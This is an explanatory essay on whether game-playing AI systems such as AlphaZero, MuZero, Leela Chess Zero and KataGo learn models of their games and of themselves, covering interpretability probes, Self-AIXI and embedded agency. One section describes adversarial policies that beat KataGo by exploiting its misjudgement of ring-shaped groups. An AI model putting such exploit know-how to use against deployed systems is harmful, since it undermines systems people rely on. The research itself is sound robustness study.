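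A more basic worry is that this small family of goals mainly tests whether an agent can judge probabilities. The robot at the lever shows no skill after its first move. Cifuentes observes that the agent could wander at random until it reached the lever, and that it only has to work out which alternative is more likely. An agent that gets such questions right will unsurprisingly have the probabilities somewhere in its policy. But a person can cook, drive and raise children competently without being able to say whether a kettle will fail more than 37 times in the next thousand uses.

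Cifuentes simplifies the questions by using goals that each offer just two sequences, such as getting a token on each of the next r pulls or getting none on the next s. Richens and colleagues expect that success at many other kinds of task would also imply a world model, but they leave identifying those tasks to future work. For now, the theorem applies to agents that can pursue *any* goal of a certain length, and we can conclude less from it about agents that are merely good at many useful things.

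### What the theorem means for AlphaZero

The theorem doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero. AlphaZero pursues one goal, and its network has no input for specifying another. Chess also violates the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because captured pieces never return and pawns never move backwards. We could fix this by treating the start of a new game as part of the environment, but AlphaZero would still have only one goal. In any case, the theorem concerns what an agent must have learned, whereas AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules.

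Only a very different chess player would meet the conditions. Suppose it moved the pieces for both sides and we could ask it for any sequence of positions, such as exchanging the queens, promoting a pawn to a knight, leaving the kings in opposite corners, then starting again in a different order. A legal chess move always has the same result, so every P would be 0 or 1 and the permitted error would be zero. The player would need to have all the rules exactly right, even if it succeeded at these requests only a tenth as often as a perfect player.

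So the theorem supports a connection between breadth of goals and knowledge of the world. Sceptics say that AlphaZero lacks a general model of the world and that a general agent would need one. The second claim is right for agents of the kind the theorem describes. But the theorem applies regardless of how the agent got its model, whether it evolved, was written by hand by engineers, or learned by maximising a single number.

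The theorem also helps supporters of *Reward is enough*, since it proves that success requires at least one ability, prediction. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a few simple tasks could force an agent to learn a model of the world, which it could then use for tasks it had never practised. But as with the forgetful squirrel, the proof doesn't show that trial and error would ever produce such an agent. The theorem's agent also takes its goals from other people, while the agent in *Reward is enough* pursues one reward of its own, so the two match only if that reward depends on doing whatever people ask.

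Richens and colleagues point out that if a general agent must contain an accurate model of its world, training one is at least as hard as learning that model. If nobody can learn in advance how an environment works, the agent would have to work that out as it went along.

The theorem concerns many goals in one environment, but general intelligence, as defined here, also covers many environments. In a 2024 paper, Richens and Everitt showed that adapting to a wide enough range of changes in the environment requires a *causal* model. Suppose a warning light in a factory comes on exactly when a machine overheats. As long as the factory stays the same, an agent can plan well knowing only that the two go together. But if someone unplugs the light, the agent needs to know that overheating turns on the light, not the reverse. Success in changing environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge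 than success at changing goals.

### What one reward leads MuZero to model

AlphaZero can't tell us what a system learns about its world when it has one reward and nobody supplies the rules. MuZero can, because it has to learn the model that it uses for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the program in terms of three functions, all of them neural networks:

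- The *representation function* turns what MuZero has observed so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward that the action should bring.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, like AlphaZero's p and v.

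MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but it applies its dynamics function to a hidden state instead of applying the rules of the game to a position.

Training starts from a recorded moment of play and runs the dynamics function forward through the actions MuZero actually took next. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted action probabilities with those the search produced, and the predicted value with the rewards over the following steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors. Training never checks whether the hidden state matches the real board or screen, so MuZero doesn't have to predict what either will look like.

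MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new standard in Atari video games. In the game Alien, for example, it scored about 713,000 points from starting positions taken from human play, compared with a human score of about 6,400. A program can therefore learn a model good enough for expert play by improving only its predictions about reward and good moves. But MuZero's designers gave it a dynamics function and a search that depends on that function, so its success is not evidence that a system would develop a model without a component designed for one.

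Grimm and colleagues, including Silver, developed a theory of such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In their theory, a model has to be right only about what its user needs from it. To define this, we choose a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. For any policy and function in these sets, we can calculate the reward the policy should collect over the next k steps, plus the value of the state in which it ends up. A model is *value equivalent* if this calculation always gives the same result in the model as in the real environment, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

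Suppose a robot is rewarded only for reaching a door, in a room where a lamp goes on and off. A model that leaves out the lamp predicts the robot's reward perfectly, but it is not enough if we ask the robot to reach the door while the lamp is on. In Theorem 1, a goal can involve any state of the environment, so an agent that has to handle all such goals must model the lamp. An agent with one reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward, which is probably a great deal in most environments.

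### How MuZero's model copes with unfamiliar play

To guarantee the best possible plan, a model must also be right about every deterministic policy, including very bad ones, because otherwise the search might mistake a bad plan for a good one. MuZero learns only from its own play. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate its model is for policies unlike the ones it played.

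Researchers trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, and compared the prediction with the reward that the same actions earned in the real environment.

For an agent's own style of play, the predictions were almost perfect over one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily over longer stretches, so even here the models were not truly value equivalent. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the larger the errors were. He and colleagues also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later and better play. The errors were large with the cart and the spacecraft. With a model like this, the search may come across a better way of playing but fail to rate it as better,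 which limits how much the agent can improve by searching more. The problem was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because the test there covered only five steps.

He and colleagues then let the search run without guidance from the network's action probabilities, so that it explored all actions equally. They also removed the learned value estimates, so that any success had to come from the model. With a perfect model, such a search can find good plans if it has enough time. With MuZero's model, it did fairly poorly at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two environments. When they restored the action probabilities, the search played better than the network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. In Breakout, it brought no improvement.

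MuZero's action probabilities direct the search towards promising moves, as in AlphaZero, but they also keep it close to familiar play, where the model is more accurate. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model helps less as a simulator than as a richer way of computing good actions and values.

The study is limited to three small, fully visible environments without chance, none of them board games, and it removed parts of MuZero that normally work together. The complete program, with its value estimates in place, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. But the results fit the theory. Training taught MuZero what mattered for one reward along the paths it usually took, and did very little to push it to learn more.

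Other training objectives might produce a broader model from the same experience. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, adds a loss term that penalises the difference between the hidden state the model predicted and the one the program computes from the actual next observation (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). He et al. expect that models trained with objectives like this, or trained to predict the whole next image, may generalise better when data is scarce, but they did not test this.

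The game also affects how much a program can leave out of its model. Much of an Atari screen is decoration, whereas almost any piece on a chessboard can decide the result. A network trained only to win at chess may therefore have to keep track of nearly the whole board, and researchers can check this by examining what its internal numbers represent.

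## What game-playing networks have learned about their games

AlphaZero's network receives the whole board before every move, so it doesn't have to remember where the pieces are. But a good player has to work out much more, such as whose king is in danger and what the opponent is threatening. Nobody gave AlphaZero these ideas. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for them inside the network.

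### Reading concepts from the network

A chess position passes through 20 layers of the network. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into 16,384 new ones, called activations. A *probe* is a small separate program used to read one concept from a layer's activations, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers adjust the weights using positions for which they know the right answer, without changing the network, and then test the probe on new positions. They keep the probe simple so that it can't easily compute the concept from scratch. If it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to identify the concept.

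McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from the parts of Stockfish's evaluation formula, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For concepts with a numerical score, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They measured success by

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error ÷ the squared error from always guessing the average)

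so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, McGrath and colleagues found an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. The probe's squared error was thus less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give.

A probe could score highly because the concept is easy to read from the board itself, or because any large network would give the same result. To check for this, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random parameters. For many concepts, probes on both scored poorly. Probes trained to predict random numbers instead of a concept scored zero. All the information a layer holds about the position comes from the position itself, but training had taught the network to put that information into a form that a simple probe could read.

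Most of these concepts became readable at around 32,000 of the million training steps. To see which ones mattered for AlphaZero's value estimate, *v*, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict it from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After about 128,000 steps, the weights that worked best were close to the piece values in chess books. Material became important to the estimate first, and king safety and mobility later. Before seeing these results, Kramnik compared games between versions of the program and described much the same order. At 16,000 steps, AlphaZero had only a crude understanding of material. The version at 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 of their games, and later versions improved most at judging attacks on the king.

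AlphaZero's representations only partly match human concepts. McGrath and colleagues could barely read some concepts from the network, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. They could read Stockfish's score for threats from the early layers, but much less well from the later ones. The network may use such information to compute something else and then discard it, or it may store it in a more complicated form.

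Some of the probe results also hinted that the network looks ahead without AlphaZero's search. One probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. Among the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's evaluation, 12 were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because its search will find the capture, but the network had apparently already factored in the loss of the queen.

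### Why an intervention is better evidence

A probe shows that a concept can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may even have found the wrong concept. For example, if the column in front of the king has no pawns in most positions where the king is in danger, a probe that detects columns without pawns would seem to detect danger.

Researchers can learn more by intervening: they change the activations that seem to carry the concept and see whether the network chooses a different move. If its choice changes in the way researchers would expect from the concept, those activations must affect what it does. Changing the board instead usually changes several concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen to safety also exposes the king. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem, but McGrath and colleagues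 warn that it may put the network in a state that no real position would produce, and the resulting moves could then be meaningless.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried an intervention of this kind on AlphaZero. They used chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each theme. For each theme they found a direction in the activations that distinguished its positions from others, then pushed the activations slightly in that direction. This could make the network choose a correct move more often, and the improvement was largest for the directions that best identified their theme in new positions. A meaningless change to the activations would be more likely to make its play worse, so the network probably uses at least some of these concepts when it chooses a move.

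### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the program's search and studied its neural network alone. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

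"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles and keeps the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that looked ahead to the rook move might store information about it in its activations for h4, while a network that chose the knight move only by recognising a familiar pattern would have no particular need to.

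For every puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one. They ran Leela's network on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the activations of a single square copied in from the changed position. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the effect was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They also measured the effect of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. On average, that effect was enough to lower the probability from 50% to only about 37%.

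They also found a connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, that often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a probe to predict where the player's next move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

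This is strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose them because they were hard to solve by rules of thumb, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it does consider several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that it calls "forgotten", and concludes that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move.

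The design and training of Leela's network helped it learn to look ahead. Its input includes, for each square, which other squares a piece could reach from there in one move. It was also trained on millions of examples to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, and learning to do something like a search would help it make those predictions.

### Planning without a model to start from

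An agent that plays Sokoban had no such examples to copy. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent called DRC. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a component for learning one. It also doesn't run a search like AlphaZero's.

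Bush and colleagues used probes to find concepts that a planner would need, then traced how plans formed in the agent's activations. They also checked that changing these plans changed the agent's behaviour. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time. The plans appeared at the same point in training as the agent began to play better when given extra computing time before acting, as we would expect if it used that time to improve its plan.

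MuZero couldn't show that a system would develop a model without a part designed for one, but the Sokoban agent comes much closer. To plan a push, the agent needs some information about what the push will do, and it got that information from training on the game. Jebari and Lundborg answered Tegmark by saying that his sheep-saving program had only learned which sequence of key presses scores best. The Sokoban result makes that answer less convincing as a general account of game-playing programs, because the agent's plans improve when it has more time, which wouldn't happen if it had only memorised a sequence. But this is only one agent, planning how to move boxes in one small and predictable world.

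### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a network holds general ideas about chess, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players don't already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that was stronger at every step of the chosen line than in the rejected ones. For plans that prevent something, they looked for a direction that was weaker.

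To test the candidates, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the moves in a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates, which turned out to be of little use. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of those that remained, because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could.

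Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
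| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king, so the extra bishop move was not wasted. In one line that followed, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

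Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, since there were only four players and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. The players may just have learned to expect strange moves, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero is better evidence that the concepts are general, because the researchers compared training on a concept's examples with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on the concept helped considerably more, including in positions the student hadn't seen.

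### Losing to weak play

KataGo, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search and learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker doesn't play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders. The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

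In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a group that loops around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save the group.

A person who understands the rule of capture can apply it to a group of any shape by looking at the empty points that remain. KataGo judges the safety of ordinary groups extremely well, so its failure with ring-shaped groups suggests that its network relies on signs that usually accompany safety, not on a rule that holds for every shape. More search doesn't reliably correct the mistake, because the network steers the search. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring.

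Self-play helps to explain why nobody noticed the weakness earlier, because a program that never attacks in this way never has to defend against it. McGrath and colleagues found that self-play can also narrow the range of moves a chess network considers. They trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, where many experts think two replies are equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred the second reply. Each network will then tend to train on many more games with its preferred reply than with the alternative.

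Training against the attack has not fixed KataGo's weakness, which suggests that rarity was not the whole problem. KataGo's developer added positions from such games to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers. One of them won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023, which ran 4,096 simulations per move. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, and the researchers trained another attacker. It won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move, about 80 times as many as AlphaZero used in training. The extra training probably helped, since these attackers won less often than the original one, but KataGo had become better at handling particular rings without learning to handle rings in general.

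Comparing KataGo with people is a little unfair to KataGo, because an attacker can practise indefinitely against an unchanging copy of the program, and no human champion has faced an opponent prepared in that way. But a strong human player who lost a huge group like this would probably watch for it in the next game, while a trained KataGo doesn't learn from its matches.

### A model of the game, but not of the world

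These networks clearly contain more than Chollet's imaginary program, which looks up the most similar stored situation. The evidence is strongest for Leela's look-ahead and the Sokoban agent's plans, because changing the activations also changed the behaviour. It is weaker for many of the human concepts in AlphaZero, which researchers have only detected with probes.

All of this knowledge is about one game. AlphaZero's activations can't represent its opponent's mood or the room where the match takes place, because the network never receives that information. Sceptics are therefore right that AlphaZero has no general model of the world, but its training did produce something like a model of its game.

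KataGo's losses also show that a correct model of what each move does isn't enough for reliable play. Its search has a perfect model of Go by the strict definition of Richens and colleagues, because people supplied the rules, but its network misjudged where a long sequence of moves would lead. MuZero had a similar weakness, since its learned model predicted less accurately as play became less familiar.

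The rings are a difficulty for the argument in *Reward is enough*. Perfect play in Go requires a player to defend them, but a player doesn't need to defend them against an opponent that never attacks them. A richer world would therefore have to include situations and opponents that expose a learner's shortcuts, and KataGo's retraining shows that even after repeated exposure, the learner may only find a slightly better shortcut.

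## How far AlphaZero models itself, and whether generality needs a self-model

KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, and nothing in the program records this weakness. If the program did record it, KataGo could search those positions more widely and would probably lose fewer games to the ring attack. Sceptics have gaps like this in mind when they say that AlphaZero has no model of itself. But the term "self-model" has several meanings, and AlphaZero has a self-model in one of those senses.

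### What AlphaZero knows about itself

The information that a system can have about itself falls roughly into five kinds.

| Kind of self-model | What the information is about | What the trained AlphaZero has |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | What the system will do next, or later | Forecasts of its own moves |
| Self-assessment | What it knows, and how far to trust its judgements | A count of how often it has examined each move |
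| Learning awareness | How training has changed it | Nothing |
| Control of learning | How it learns, in a form that lets it change the method | Nothing |
| Self-location | Its place in the world, including the body or machine it runs on | Which pieces are its own |

AlphaZero is trained to predict its own moves. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities, *p*, to match those of the search, so they predict what AlphaZero will choose after looking further ahead. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about MuZero and similar programs, which in a way predict improvements to their own policies.

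The search uses these forecasts for both players, so it models AlphaZero and its opponent, which in self-play is a copy, as playing roughly the moves that the network favours. The value estimate, *v*, likewise predicts the result of a game in which AlphaZero plays both sides. KataGo works in much the same way, which may be one reason why an opponent that plays nothing like KataGo can beat it.

Predicting a result is different from knowing how reliable the prediction is. AlphaZero should give a value near 0 to a dead draw, and also to a wild position that either side is equally likely to win. That single number can't distinguish the two positions or show whether the network has been trained on anything similar. The search keeps one useful record, a count of its visits to each move, which it uses to return to moves it has explored less. This is a crude form of self-assessment, but people wrote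 it into the search, and it measures how much the program has explored a move rather than how accurately it has evaluated it.

AlphaZero has no information about its own learning. Its network takes in a board position and has no input for the number of training steps, the size of the loss or the games it lost earlier. If someone loaded the same parameters onto a new machine, the copy would play identically without having trained. AlphaZero's moves become training data, so they affect what it learns next. But it chooses moves because they look strong or because the program adds some randomness, never because they would help it learn.

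The network also has no information about the machine that runs it. Its input represents its own pieces and the opponent's in separate layers, which is the closest it comes to distinguishing itself from anything else.

### An ideal agent that leaves itself out

A quick argument that generality doesn't need a self-model is that AIXI, which doesn't model itself, achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

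AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. After each observation, it raises the weight of the environments that predicted it well and lowers the weight of the others. For each possible action, it then works out the total reward it could expect if it made the best choice at every later step, averaged over the environments by weight. It takes the action with the highest figure. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* with the largest

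Q*(h, a)

where h is everything that has happened so far, and the star means that all later choices are the best ones available.

AIXI therefore does not need to predict its own behaviour separately. It searches every possible future to work out what it should do, and the answer also tells it what it will do. No computer could carry out this search, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a theory than an algorithm.

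The argument also depends on how the framework separates an agent from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls agents like AIXI *decoupled*. AIXI sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can change or inspect the process that chooses its actions. A robot, by contrast, runs on a computer that people can move, copy or switch off, and other agents can study the robot and try to predict it. AIXI could represent that rewards might stop after a certain action, but not that the action destroyed the machine doing the calculation.

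Designing an agent that is part of its own world is the problem of *embedded agency*. Putting AIXI into its world raises a mathematical problem. A Bayesian learner such as AIXI updates the weights of its hypotheses, and it can be relied on to reach accurate predictions if one of those hypotheses is true. Researchers call this condition a *grain of truth*. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses.

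*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a similar circularity for agents that predict the results of their own behaviour. The agent's hypotheses must include a correct account of those results, but the results depend on its behaviour, which depends on its predictions. One solution is to give the agent a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device. This makes the mathematics consistent, but it doesn't give engineers anything they could use in a real system.

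Ngo made a less technical case for self-knowledge in 2020, when he listed six abilities that make a system goal-directed. He put self-awareness first, by which he meant the system's understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it. The other five are considering long plans, judging plans by their outcomes, caring about large-scale effects, sticking to a single plan, and adapting that plan when circumstances change.

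Ngo's list describes agency, though, and he treats each ability as a matter of degree. He thinks a system trained on abstract data might develop a sophisticated model of the world that doesn't include the system itself. He can also imagine a language model that has none of the six abilities but answers questions no human can. His account therefore supports the claim that a general *agent* needs some self-location, but not that all broad intelligence does.

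The AIXI argument and Ngo's list are compatible. An agent without a self-model can be as general as Legg and Hutter's measure allows if it is outside its world and can search without limit. No real machine meets either condition, so the remaining question is how much self-knowledge an agent needs when it is part of its world and has limited computing time.

### Predicting yourself instead of searching

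Catt and colleagues designed a variant called Self-AIXI to see whether self-prediction could replace AIXI's search. Self-AIXI has AIXI's model of the environment, and adds a second model of its own policy. It begins with a large set of policies that it might turn out to be following, each with a weight. Every time it acts, it raises the weight of the policies that gave that action a high probability. It then chooses the action with the largest

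Q^ζ(h, a)

where ζ is the weighted average of the policies. AIXI asks how much reward an action would bring if it made perfect choices afterwards. Self-AIXI asks how much the action would bring if it went on behaving as its self-model predicts.

Suppose a robot can recharge now for a reward of 1, or go into a cellar where pressing a switch brings a reward of 3 and anything else brings nothing. AIXI would value the cellar at 3 and go in. Self-AIXI starts with two policies for predicting what the robot would do. One has a weight of 0.2 and presses the switch nine times in ten, while the other has a weight of 0.8 and presses it one time in ten. Together they give a probability of 0.26 that the robot would press the switch, so Self-AIXI values the cellar at only 0.78 and the robot recharges.

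If the robot did find itself in the cellar, it would press the switch, because 3 is better than nothing. The weight of the first policy would then rise from 0.2 to 0.69. The predicted chance of pressing would rise to 0.65 and the value of the cellar to 1.96, so the robot would go in from then on. Each choice improves slightly on what the self-model predicted, and the self-model learns from the improvement. AlphaZero's network learns from its search in a similar loop.

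Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as the agent gains experience. They also compared runnable approximations of the two agents in five small environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

The cellar example also shows the weak point in the proof. A robot that always recharges may never learn that it would press the switch. The proof excludes such cases by assuming, roughly, that the gap between the agent's prospects and the best possible is not much larger after actions it doesn't take than after actions it does. Catt and colleagues call this assumption plausible, but Kim and Lee object that it is ad hoc. They prove a similar result without it for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random, which would eventually lead the robot into the cellar.

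Kim and Lee also describe an agent that has no separate model of the environment or its own policy. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but again sometimes chooses at random. If its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, its long-run performance can come as close as we like to the best possible. Its predictions still depend on how it will behave later, so they contain some information about the agent, much as AlphaZero's value estimate does. But nobody could read its future actions from the predictions alone.

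These results suggest that self-prediction saves effort. An agent that can't search every future must estimate what it will do later, and its past behaviour is a good basis for that estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan the same way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. Someone considering a year's gym membership does better to predict how often she will really go than to assume she will go three times a week.

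Self-AIXI is still decoupled. It models its policy and its environment separately, and its model of the environment doesn't include the agent itself.

### When other agents resemble you

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each hypothesis their *embedded Bayesian agent* considers describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent uses the same model to predict its own actions and its observations. Its own behaviour can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, particularly about agents that resemble it.

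The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. Two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A decoupled agent treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. It defects because that brings more whatever the other copy does, so both copies get 1. An embedded agent predicts that its copy will choose as it does, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates.

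Cooperation can be the better choice even when the resemblance is imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating brings 3s on average and defecting brings s + 5(1 − s). With these payoffs, cooperation is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is rational. Under *causal decision theory*, the orthodox view, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues favour *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about what happens. They argue that this suits embedded agents, since programs with a common origin tend to behave alike. Their universal agent expects some resemblance from the start because it considers universes with shorter descriptions more likely, and a universe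 with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

AlphaZero's training could never have rewarded this kind of cooperation, because the program played its copies only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a world where similar agents interact in more varied ways, predicting oneself could bring more reward, so *Reward is enough* would count self-prediction among the abilities needed there. Trial and error may not produce it, though. The results that Meulemans and colleagues prove about how these agents converge when they interact also assume a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's prior gives some probability to the environment it is actually in, including the other agents.

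Self-prediction might still arise even if no one designs for it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI agents built on language models use a single model to predict both actions and observations, as their embedded agents do. A system that learns to continue a record of its own actions and observations has to predict itself, because its actions are part of the record.

### Robots that learn about their own bodies

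Robots can also learn self-models from experience. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in *Science* a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It made a movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several body models that could explain them. It then chose a new movement for which the models predicted different results, and repeated the process. Once it had a good model, it used it to work out how to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new gait.

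In 2022, Lipson's group at Columbia University reported that a robot arm had learned from camera images which parts of space its body would occupy in any position. The arm could use this self-model to plan movements around obstacles.

Both robots had a limited form of self-location, which was clearly useful because a robot that can't tell it has lost part of a leg will plan walks it can't carry out. But in both cases the researchers designed a component to hold the self-model and trained it to be accurate. The robots show that a machine can learn facts about itself by the same methods it uses to learn about other things, but they don't show whether a machine trained only to walk as far as possible would develop a self-model unprompted.

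### Who does the reflecting

Sceptics put more weight on AlphaZero's lack of a model of its own learning. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent can't keep improving across many areas unless it can evaluate and adapt how it learns. They divide this ability into knowing one's own strengths and the available ways of learning, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan is working. Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but lacks agility, works out which drills will help, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops working.

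In most machines that improve themselves, people have done this thinking in advance. Liu and van der Schaar call such outside control *extrinsic*, and expect it to fail in two situations. The first is when an agent moves to a new area, where the old method may not work. For example, a method for improving reasoning may be useless for learning fine movements. The second is when the agent becomes more capable, and the method may no longer suit it. A system that learns from its own answers, for instance, stops improving if it gets better at producing answers than at checking them.

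Their case studies differ in how much the program controls its own learning. A 2022 program called STaR attempts reasoning problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trains on it. People designed every part of this loop, and the program never assesses what it can do. Voyager, an agent based on a language model that plays the video game Minecraft, has more control. It stores each new skill as code, keeps track of what it can already do, and chooses its next task accordingly. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a course of tasks designed by an expert. But it can't change its procedure for learning skills.

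Voyager's designers built in this self-assessment by having it keep a record of its skills, although the language model decides what to do with the record. The comparison shows that self-assessment can help an agent choose what to learn, but not that a system without it must stop improving. Liu and van der Schaar say their hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

AlphaZero is an awkward case for Liu and van der Schaar. It went from random play to superhuman play using a training loop that people had fixed in advance. Self-play always supplied an opponent of the right strength, so no part of the system had to assess the player and pick suitable practice. The rules of the game determined every result, so the results remained a reliable check however strong the player became. Liu and van der Schaar could fairly reply that AlphaZero stayed within one game, where a fixed method is most likely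 to suit the whole task. People would have had to design another method for it to learn a language.

However, a machine might design the learning rule. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, who later joined Ineffable Intelligence, and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had used a computer to discover a rule for reinforcement learning. People normally write the formula that turns experience into changes in the policy, as they did for AlphaZero. Oh and colleagues replaced that formula with a second neural network. It took in what an agent had done, predicted and received as reward, and produced targets for the agent to learn from. Many agents learned this way in many simulated environments, and the researchers adjusted the second network so that the agents would collect more reward.

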